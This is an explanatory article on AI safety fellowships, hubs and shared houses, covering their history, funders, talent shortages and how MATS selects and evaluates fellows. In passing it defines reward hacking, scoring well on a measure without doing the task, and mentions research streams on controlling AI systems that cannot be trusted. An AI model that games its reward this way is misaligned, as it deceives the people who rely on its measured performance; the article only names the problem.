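# Fellowships, shared houses and hubs in AI safety: how they build a professional network outside universities, and with what results

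## What these programmes are and why they grew outside universities

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Most sciences train newcomers in doctoral programmes, but AI safety has relied far more on fellowships, which are fixed-term, usually selective programmes that give a cohort mentors, peers and a project, often for about three months. The field also has hubs, which are shared offices or venues for people from several organisations, and group houses, where people from the same community live together. Organisers and funders call all this field-building, because it adds to the number, skill or connectedness of people in a field and leaves the research to others. Much of it grew out of two social movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community, and a few donors pay for most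 of it.

### Three communities and how far they overlap

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) observes that people in the field tend to talk about catastrophic risks from future systems. Read literally, the term is broader. The paper calls this literal reading the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. Researchers who study present-day harms, such as biased hiring software, mostly work under a separate name, AI ethics. The narrower usage reflects who built the field, largely people worried about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

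Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It focused mainly on poverty at first. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces the movement partly to Peter Singer's 1972 argument for a duty to relieve distant suffering, and to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up in 2007. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, while 54% ticked at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". By 2024, around 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). The more engaged members leaned further towards AI. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest funder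 of AI safety field-building, but it has also promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

The rationalist community is a network that formed around two blogs, first Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, using probability theory and research on cognitive bias. They became concerned about the danger from AI early, in large part because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wrote about it at length. Members are not obliged to give to charity.

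The essay *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* judges that most people who identify with either effective altruism (EA) or the rationality movement don't identify with the other. It cites a 2024 LessWrong survey in which a quarter of respondents identified as effective altruists, and a 2024 EA survey in which 7% of respondents had learned about EA through LessWrong. These figures are rough because volunteers answered both surveys, but they fit the essay's judgement. In some cities the two groups hardly mix, whereas in the San Francisco Bay Area they mix heavily. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, written around 2022, puts the greatest overlap in Berkeley and attributes it to the cluster of organisations there that work on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values.

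Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, go further and argue that the overlapping communities have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They say web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. The survey figures are compatible with this. A malaria donor in Manchester may never meet a forecasting enthusiast in Boston, but people who work on AI risk in Berkeley meet through both movements. Critics Gebru and Torres (2024) group effective altruism and rationalism with transhumanism and four other ideologies, and trace all seven to a second wave of eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up their argument. This claim about intellectual ancestry gives a prospective fellow little information about how any given programme runs.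 *Whose Safety?* and the field's own members agree, though, that the community developed mainly outside universities.

### From the first institute to the first fellowships

The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. LessWrong followed in 2009. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer is a news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.) In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) spun off from MIRI to teach reasoning techniques in workshops. In one technique, goal factoring, participants split an activity into the aims it serves and then look for a better way to achieve each. The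 workshops also gave people who had been reading the same essays a reason to meet.

In the summer of 2013, Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation, ran the first effective altruism summit, which lasted a week. Morgan, writing from the summit in *Effective Altruism Summit*, said she was living in a house with 75 other effective altruists, with a second house down the road for sleeping. HuffPost later put the number at 60, and an undated Idealist listing, also titled *Effective Altruism Summit*, places the event in Oakland. Eight organisations introduced themselves on the first day, including MIRI, CFAR, Leverage and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The keynote speakers included Karnofsky, whose GiveWell had by then partnered with the foundation behind today's Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, now another of the field's main donors. So charity evaluators, AI researchers and future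 funders already knew each other through a shared house some years before anyone ran an AI safety fellowship. Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, later wrote that its new hires also typically lived in the main building for a few months before moving out.

Ideas and money then shifted towards AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine-learning researchers a technical agenda in 2016. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the five problems on that agenda as negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on the measure without doing the task), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change.

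A change inside effective altruism probably did more to create the fellowships. Early members had praised "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. According to the EA Forum history, the central organisations played this down from about 2015 because billionaires such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had committed large sums, and the main shortage now seemed to be people with the right skills rather than money. AI safety was an extreme case, with a small funding gap and a large need for technical talent, so donors had a reason to pay for training.

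AI Safety Camp started in 2018 and put newcomers into small teams, each with a research question. MATS, now short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22 and matched early-career researchers with established mentors. By the summer of 2022, it was one of several programmes bringing people to Berkeley. That year the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave the field large sums through the FTX Future Fund, as Ahmed and colleagues describe. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt before the end of the year, the fund dissolved, and projects that had counted on it had to look for other funding.

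### Why the field did not simply use PhD programmes

For a long time, few academics wanted to work on AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most of his colleagues wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Some academics did work on it, notably Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at UC Berkeley in 2016. But students had few supervisors to choose from, and US federal agencies had little interest in funding the work. People concerned about AI risk may also have kept their distance from mainstream academics. In the 2024 EA survey, respondents who deferred more to mainstream experts gave AI risks lower priority.

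Cost, the reason people cite most readily, explains why research moved into companies better than it explains the fellowships. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer, and the strongest models were closed to everyone but their developers. But fellows don't train frontier models. MATS currently gives each fellow $2,000 a week for computing, or $24,000 over its twelve weeks, which a decently funded university laboratory could match. Krueger pointed out that access varies inside the companies too, where some employees report having little more than academics do. Fellowships can instead offer regular contact with a mentor who works at a frontier company or close to one.

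Speed is the stronger argument, at least for those who expect powerful AI soon. A doctorate can take six years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years would feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation group Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, which he likened to three years anywhere else. The argument depends on the forecast being right. Someone who skipped a doctorate in 2016 because they expected AI to transform the world by 2022 gave up six years of training for nothing. Forecast timelines have shortened again since then, this time with a good deal of visible progress to support them.

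Some of the reasons had little to do with universities. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside academia had given him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, they were busy, and nobody wanted to write them. These answers suggest that the community was comfortable with its own forums, and they lend some support to the charge that it became insular.

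The first of these obstacles has largely gone. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says that academia has no trouble finding students. Funders have followed. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that concentrates on academic research, made 27 AI safety grants in 2025, and Coefficient Giving has put an initial $10 million towards an institute where the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman will encourage top mathematicians to work on the problem. Fellowships have not shrunk in response, and Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. A student can now treat a fellowship as a trial before a doctorate or a break during one, so fewer and fewer people have to choose between the two.

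### The main types of programme

The terms below come mostly from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a public tracker last updated in November. Those for the hub come from Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. Programme names can be somewhat misleading. A "residency" can be a salaried research post or a house shared by video makers, and programmes called "fellowships" last from a few weeks to a year or more.

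| Type | Example | What a participant does | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote part-time research | AI Safety Camp | Joins a small team on a set project, alongside a job or studies | Team applications opened 13 November 2026 |
| Full-time research fellowship | MATS, Berkeley and London | Works on a research project with a mentor for 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6–12 months | $1,250 a week, plus computing and housing support |
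| Policy or newsroom placement | Tarbell Fellowship | Reports on AI from within a news organisation | Applications for 2027–28 closed 22 November 2026 |
| Residency | MATS Residency, in London, Berkeley or Washington | Pursues an independent research agenda for 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year; up to 30 residents a year |
| Hub | Foresight's nodes in San Francisco and Berlin | Works on their own project among other members | Grants, office space and computing, together or separately |
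| Creator residency | The content houses of 2026 | Lives with other online creators and makes videos or posts about AI | Vary by house |

The types also form a rough progression. Someone might try a remote project first, go on to MATS and then apply for a residency, which is closer to a job than to training because it pays a salary. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) compares individual mentors' projects, using the public project lists of MATS, AI Safety Camp, Pivotal and SPAR. This approach is sensible because two fellows in the same cohort may have quite different experiences depending on their stream, meaning the group of places in a fellowship assigned to one mentor or team.

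### Who pays

Most of the money comes from people who made fortunes in technology. Coefficient Giving draws mainly on Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals include funding for large research organisations, so fellowships and hubs receive only part of them.

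*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists Coefficient Giving alongside other donors. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at $400 million, based on public grants from two funds. The digest's figures are often best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
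| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Major donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
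| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. That would be a real change for a field used to one dominant donor, but it rests on rough estimates. The Longview figure is double what the group moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at how much of a $1 billion budget for all causes will go to safety. Some of the newer funders are not new to the field. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, runs LessWrong and the Berkeley venue Lighthaven as well as the grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons.

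Individuals and new projects usually turn to smaller funds. Manifund, an open platform where independent regrantors can decide within days, made 234 grants from about $6 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000, though it is in a transitional period and payments may be late. Among the largest funders, Coefficient Giving describes its grantmakers' time as the main limit on its growth. It has simplified approvals so that a typical grant needs only one signature besides the investigator's. Its grant for Tsimerman's institute took twelve days from the first conversation.

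How long the boom lasts depends partly on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied a possible further $40 billion a year to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter wondered whether that might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in such a world. Programmes with staff and leases would still have to pay salaries and rent.

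## Choosing the programme's aim and selecting fellows

Once a programme has money, its organisers have to decide whom to train and for what work. Most have chosen junior researchers. Since late 2025 several field-builders have argued that AI safety now needs other kinds of people more, though they disagree about which kinds. The choice of whom to train also limits how a programme can select fellows, since a test that identifies good experimenters probably won't identify good managers or founders.

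### Which people the field lacks

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) is the broadest attempt at an answer. In late April 2026, Weronika Żurek gathered every post and document on hiring in the field that she could find from roughly the previous three years. She had been around AI safety for only four months, and she warns that much of her material comes from a few people who publish a lot, mainly MATS, its director Ryan Kidd, and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. They know the market well, but they also train or fund the people they describe as scarce.

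Żurek thinks junior researchers are the only group the field produces in quantity. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, had published the same range a little earlier, so both figures probably come from one estimate. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, Kairos (2026) took the range from a projection that mixed public and private data and extrapolated from figures up to late 2024. The projection covers 20 programmes, including AI Safety Camp, whose participants keep their jobs or studies, so it doesn't mean that 2,000 people will be looking for full-time work. It may also count some people twice. Christopher Clay reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

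Żurek estimates from her own unpublished research that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and says that many take fewer people than they have room for. She suspects that they lose promising applicants more or less at random, because reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each.

The strongest evidence is for a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described a field with many able junior researchers and too few people to supervise them, since a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people well. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision. Żurek reports that research by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, supports this. The sample was small and chosen by MATS, so it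 can't replace a labour-market survey, but people with a vacancy and nobody to supervise the new hire are well placed to describe this problem.

Teichman's interviewees also expected AI to raise hiring standards. Senior engineers could tell when AI-written code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and built something that had to be rewritten. The interviewees expected demand for junior people who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. An earlier MATS report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), had distinguished Iterators, who run experiments within an established approach, from Connectors, who come up with new approaches. In late 2025 employers still mainly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman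 replied that MATS hadn't specifically checked.

If supervision is the limiting factor, a larger junior cohort may mostly increase competition for the same jobs, and some fellows who are hired will take posts that equally good people would have filled. One alternative is to train research managers, who keep other people's projects moving and, as Żurek points out, needn't be great researchers themselves. Another is to recruit people who are already senior in a neighbouring field such as information security. Nearly half of the AI company positions on one job board she cites required security skills, which very few programmes teach.

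Kairos uses "generalists" to mean programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff and field-builders. It says research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. It bases this on about 30 conversations with senior staff and some recent hiring rounds at organisations it doesn't name. In the same post, Kairos announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists that it runs with the Berkeley hub Constellation, so it was also promoting its own solution to the shortage.

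Kairos contrasts 20 research fellowships with seven others, which train around 300 people a year. But Kairos also says that a few hundred people do non-research work today, compared with a few thousand researchers, so the two kinds of programme are of similar size relative to the jobs that exist. Its argument is stronger when limited to field-builders. The seven programmes cover journalism, entrepreneurship, communications and government as well as student organising, and Kairos estimates that the routes meant for field-builders lead to only five to ten hires a year.

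The severity of the shortage depends on what employers require. Their core requirements are commitment to the mission, general competence and "meaningful AI safety context", and the last rules out nearly everyone outside the field. *AI Safety Is Maturing* (2026) draws on seven interviews and a written reply from people at AI safety organisations. Several of them thought a competent senior professional could learn enough context in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions and considered the hire's effect very significant. Another, a small and established research organisation, said that finding generalists was not among its main problems. A commenter who had run a regional AI safety group doubted that weeks could be enough without extensive individual mentoring.

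The follow-up, *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety* (2026), adds 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who immediately looked qualified. That is hard to reconcile with Kairos's figure of zero to five unless the two used different standards. The shortage is probably real for employers who want someone who is both an experienced operator and an insider, and much milder for those willing to teach the context.

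**Grantmakers.** Żurek repeats an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving extended a hiring round in May 2026 because too few people had applied. It said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. A commenter asked why this required rare talent. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily to hand out millions after a month or two of study, and said he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. The post's author replied that most of the new capacity would go into working out what was missing and finding founders for it, which takes much longer per dollar than answering applications.

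He also said that people straight out of university could do the job, and named four colleagues as examples. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The profession's small size matters more for someone designing a fellowship, because a single cohort of 30 good grantmakers would enlarge it by half or more. That could justify a small programme but hardly a permanent large one.

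The evidence on policy people and communicators is thin. Żurek counts 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and guesses that a few hundred people finish them each year. Unpublished data she saw suggest a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. But the fullest public source dates from 2023, and she is less certain about this area than about any other. Teichman's smaller set of governance interviews led him to a similar view, that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works. Kairos lists communications professionals among the hardest people to find but gives no separate numbers for them. Creator residencies are one recent attempt to supply communicators.

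### The argument about founders

In *AI Safety Undervalues Founders*, published in November 2025, Kidd (2025) argued that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers, and too little to people who start organisations. He acknowledged a personal stake in the matter and described the post as "a lot of hot takes". Part of his case is that the field is growing too slowly. Applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, and those from would-be fellows faster still, but the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. At that rate the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Kidd would like it to grow 10 to 100 times larger in that time, which would take annual growth of a third to more than three-quarters. He doesn't think existing organisations can hire that fast, so he wants more people to found new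 ones.

He also thinks that the people who worry most about catastrophe tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, so they are not natural founders. Research posts, he adds, offer better pay and access to advisers than founding an organisation does.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, agreed that more people should found organisations but thought the argument for it was weak. He wrote that if growth is the aim, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb enormous numbers of people. He thinks that would be bad, which to him shows that growth is the wrong aim. He worried about who would found the new organisations. AI safety organisations have no market to correct them when they drift away from the problem, so he thought their leaders need their own strategic understanding, which they should demonstrate by writing in public or acquire from a mentor who has done so. He expected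 that young people who were simply encouraged to start something would end up making training environments and selling them to the large AI companies.

Their sharpest disagreement was about selection. Kidd had written that growth needn't lower quality, because programmes like MATS can keep high standards at the later stages. Habryka replied that a larger field attracts people who want its money and prestige, and that these people learn what assessors look for and, in the worst case, work to weaken the assessors' judgement. Kidd said he felt little pressure of this kind and that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought the median participant had become worse over several cohorts and claimed that half the participants couldn't say why AI might be an existential risk.

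Kidd called that claim incorrect and cited a fall in the acceptance rate from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, along with rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. As Habryka pointed out, a low acceptance rate doesn't answer his concern, because he was worried about more people trying to get through the filter. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that fellows had moved away from strategy documents and towards experiments, but thought this was good. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what MATS is for. A programme that supplies research teams with good experimenters can improve every year by its own standard while becoming less useful to someone looking for future leaders.

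Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, a funder, makes a related case for founders in *The Case for AI Safety Capacity-Building Work*. She argues that many recent hires at places such as Apollo, METR and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting field-building organisations or joining them early. Her reason is the multiplier argument, that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem roughly doubles your own contribution. In her team's 2023 survey, 60% of 329 respondents listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. She acknowledges that her team found some of the respondents through those same organisations. People may also remember a funder's projects more readily when the funder is asking. Taken at face value, the survey is evidence for field-building in general, but much weaker evidence that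 founders are what the field now lacks.

One reader of Kidd's post thought multiplier effects were easy to overestimate, because recruits tend to drift from the hard, important problem to an easier, unimportant one. Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Nobody seems to know how many organisations start each year (she guesses in the low tens) or how many survive, and she knows of no incubator that has reported a lack of good applicants. An organiser can avoid some of this uncertainty by starting with particular vacancies and identifying who would employ the graduates and who would supervise them.

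### How MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026

The most detailed public account of selection in this field is an unsigned analysis of admissions at MATS (2026), dated 10 May 2026 and written to inform the design of the autumn round. It draws on applications, mentor evaluations and alumni data from five cohorts. It shouldn't be taken as an official statement, but it fits the outline that MATS (2026) gave applicants in a post about the summer programme.

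According to that post, applications were open from 16 December to 18 January and took most people one or two hours. Further tests ran from late January through March, and decisions went out between mid-March and early April. About 2,200 people applied, so applicants spent somewhere between 2,200 and 4,400 hours in total before anyone took a test. This was the first time that MATS ran the whole review centrally. In earlier cohorts, streams had reviewed their own applicants, with some central review added for the cohort just before this one.

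In the first stage, applicants described their background and chose one or more tracks: empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, or compute infrastructure. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum and suggested streams for the others. In the second stage, a language model scored applicants' materials against written rubrics, and roughly the top 600 went on to the mentors. (A more detailed page counts 791 people who applied to streams in the empirical track alone, possibly because it includes people whom MATS advanced as special cases or to top up the numbers.) In the third stage, applicants chose particular streams, and each stream reviewed and ranked its own applicants. Depending on the stream, applicants might face reference checks, a coding test, a work test or an interview. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18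 applicants, and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

This gives language models an unusually large role. Żurek heard that people who run such programmes are usually very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except perhaps to reject obvious mismatches. The MATS analysis found that applicants whose text a detection tool flagged as AI-written were implicitly penalised, and its author thought the policy on AI use should be more explicit.

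In the empirical track, by far the largest, the score that decided who went on to the mentors was

*score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the streams they want, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.60 if distant.

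An invented applicant, marked out of ten for ease of reading (the real scores run from 0 to 4), has 8 for research skills and 6 for soft skills. Her marks of 6 in machine-learning engineering, 8 in software engineering and 7 in mathematics combine to give 6.8 for technical execution. If her research was directly relevant, she gets 4.00 points for research, 2.38 for technical execution and 0.90 for soft skills, a total of 7.28. If it was in an adjacent field, her research points fall to 3.40 and her total to 6.68. If it was in a distant field, they fall to 2.40 and her total to 5.68, which is 1.6 points less than she would get for directly relevant research with the same abilities.

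She would need near-perfect marks for both technical execution and soft skills to make that up, since a 10 would add only 1.12 points for the first and 0.60 for the second. The multiplier also takes more points from strong researchers than from weak ones. Someone from a distant field loses 40% of their research mark, which lowers the total score by 1.6 points if the mark was an 8 but by only 0.8 if it was a 4. There is a case for some discount, since twelve weeks leave little time to learn a new subject. But when the author wrote, the cohort had not yet produced any ratings to test whether 40% is the right size.

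A single formula is also a compromise between mentors who want different people. Mentors in interpretability streams, which study the inner workings of AI models, gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Those in control and oversight streams, which try to keep an AI system in check even if it can't be trusted, valued software engineering and soft skills. The author suggests giving reviewers separate advisory scores for each group of related streams. A smaller programme with two or three mentors could skip the formula and ask each mentor what they need.

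### How well applications predict performance

The composite score predicts to some degree which applicants mentors want. *Does the Composite Score Predict Stream Rankings?*, one of 31 parts of the MATS analysis, measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 across the whole empirical pool, but this overstates how well the score predicts mentors' preferences, because applicants whom it kept from reaching the mentors could not be ranked. Among those who did reach the mentors, the AUC was 0.68.

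The author recommends setting a firm minimum score in future, at about the 30th to 40th percentile of applicants who reach the mentors, arguing that mentors essentially never rank people below it. The detailed figures are reason for more caution. About 260 of the 791 had scores in the bottom three-fifths of the whole pool, roughly the group that such a minimum would remove. Mentors ranked about 22 of them, or one in seven of all the empirical applicants they ranked. The reviewers' time saved may justify losing such applicants.

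Predicting mentors' choices is easier than predicting how fellows will do. Across three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, predicted admission fairly well, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but their correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows was about zero. The author advises dropping the test or giving it much less weight.

That advice may go a little too far. Mentors rate only the people they admitted, most of whom did well on the test, and those admitted despite a poor score presumably had other strengths. Similarly, height hardly distinguishes good professional basketball players from average ones, yet short people rarely become professionals. The finding is a good reason not to rank strong candidates by their coding scores, but a weaker reason to abolish a minimum score.

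The whole application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better than the coding test alone. *What Application Features Predict Mentor-Eval Scores?* used test results and education, and for the two later cohorts added reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. The table shows the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that these features accounted for (R²), alongside the ratings themselves from *Has Selection Quality Improved Across Cohorts?*.

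| Cohort | Mean mentor rating, out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher | R² of application features | Fellows in the R² calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.20 | 22% | not given | – |
| 7 | 7.34 | 33% | 0.077 | 57 |
| 8 | 7.16 | 25% | 0.339 | 67 |
| 9 | 7.52 | 40% | 0.264 | 55 |

The author's summary figure of less than a quarter of the variation fits cohort 7, is slightly low for cohort 9 and is wrong for cohort 8, where it was a third. With seven or more features and about 60 fellows, some of the fit will be chance, but a calculation confined to people who got in also understates how well an application separates them from everyone else. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, though publication record was the most consistent. Much of the remaining variation probably depends on things that no form can capture, such as whether the fellow and the mentor get on and whether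 the project works.

The ratings also bear on the disagreement between Kidd and Habryka. Kidd, writing before cohort 9 had run, described a consistent increase, while Habryka described a decline. Over the three cohorts before cohort 9, the average rating rose slightly and then fell, which supports neither claim for those years. Cohort 9 had the best ratings of the four, but one cohort isn't enough to show a trend. The ratings can't settle Habryka's real complaint either. Mentors rate AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission separately from research ability, but all the marks rise and fall together, and a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation. If new mentors care mainly about machine learning, a fellow who is good at it may get high marks for everything.

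Experienced researchers who meet newcomers in person don't predict much better. *Evaluations (of New AI Safety Researchers) Can Be Noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) includes a note from an anonymous senior researcher who listed 60 junior people he or she had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated each person's promise on a ten-point scale, both as it had seemed when they met and as it seemed when the list was made. The average change was only 0.05, so the first impressions were neither too high nor too low on average. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, nearly half the width of the 5-to-8 range in which most ratings fell. The two people who later looked most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher was guessing the original ratings years later, and hindsight usually makes old judgements look better than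 they were, so the true errors may have been larger.

LawrenceC, then at the Alignment Research Center, wrote the post because he kept meeting people who had given up after one rejection. In 2015 an organiser had told him that he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute. His colleague Beth Barnes, who by then ran the centre's evaluations project, had twice come close to losing a job. These stories show that capable people fail these tests, but a rejected applicant can't estimate the odds from them because they come only from people who eventually succeeded. In the MATS analysis, returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they pass the early stages more often.

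All this favours a selection process that rules out clearly unsuited applicants and spends little effort choosing among the rest. One part of the analysis calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". A programme could draw lots among applicants near the cutoff without losing much quality, and those not drawn would form a fair comparison group for measuring its effect.

### References and the people who don't have them

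In the MATS analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. It was also modestly associated with better mentor ratings later on, but other parts of the application mostly accounted for that link. The author notes that the reference findings rest on small samples, but still recommends flagging references from AI safety organisations to reviewers as a useful, low-effort signal. This recommendation is in tension with the advice on the coding test, which also predicted selection much better than later performance.

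Employers have reasons to care about who vouches for a candidate. Teichman's interviewees valued direct experience of working with someone, or an endorsement from a colleague they trusted, above credentials, interviews and even publications. They found ordinary academic letters nearly worthless, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Written applications have also lost value now that AI can produce a good one in minutes. A recruiter in *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety* described applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs during a call. If Habryka is right that people adapt to whatever filter they face, a known researcher's word is one of the harder things to fake, and a programme that ignored references might end up selecting applicants for their skill at filling in forms.

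Almost the only way to get such a reference is to have already worked in the field. A good physicist or civil servant applying to MATS's empirical track can lose up to 40% of the research mark because their experience is in a distant field, and they also lack the type of reference that helps most with mentors. Many people get one through a fellowship, so a first admission makes a second easier. This may partly explain why some of the alumni in Clay's profiles held more than one fellowship. MATS says that it welcomes talented applicants whom traditional pipelines may overlook and that it doesn't require machine-learning experience. About half of its fellows are international, so it is clearly open to some kinds of outsider, though they will often have found a way to meet people in the field first.

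Chance meetings matter a lot in some careers. In one of the accounts that Bergal collected, Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, in a hot tub at a student retreat. Kaufman had also been through MATS, so he wasn't judged on that conversation alone, but people can't apply for a chance meeting as they can for a fellowship.

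The barrier can be even higher for people in mid-career. Most of the organisations in *AI Safety Is Maturing* filled their generalist posts through personal connections. In follow-up interviews, five people on the hiring side described asking questions about commitment that in practice measured familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they used the right vocabulary. Three organisations said they had difficulty judging credentials from elsewhere. One reader with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work, though her job had mostly been making quick decisions with too little information. The experienced candidates had mostly come forward in response to the first article about barriers, so they probably had worse luck than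 most. The hiring-side accounts are harder to discount because those people were describing their own practice.

Some remedies take little effort. Teichman suggests that mentors give every departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Programmes could send the same form to a laboratory head or a manager in another profession, and reviewers would learn more from it than from a letter of praise. Work tests also help, because they let applicants the reviewers don't know show what they can do. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in its work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

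Tests also burden candidates, especially those with jobs and families. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, for a post managing a small team. In-person trials lasting several days are difficult for anyone who needs a visa. Organisers may not hear much about these problems from candidates. One said they kept their criticism to themselves because the organisation asking for feedback also gave references and was in close touch with others they might apply to.

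## Running a research fellowship

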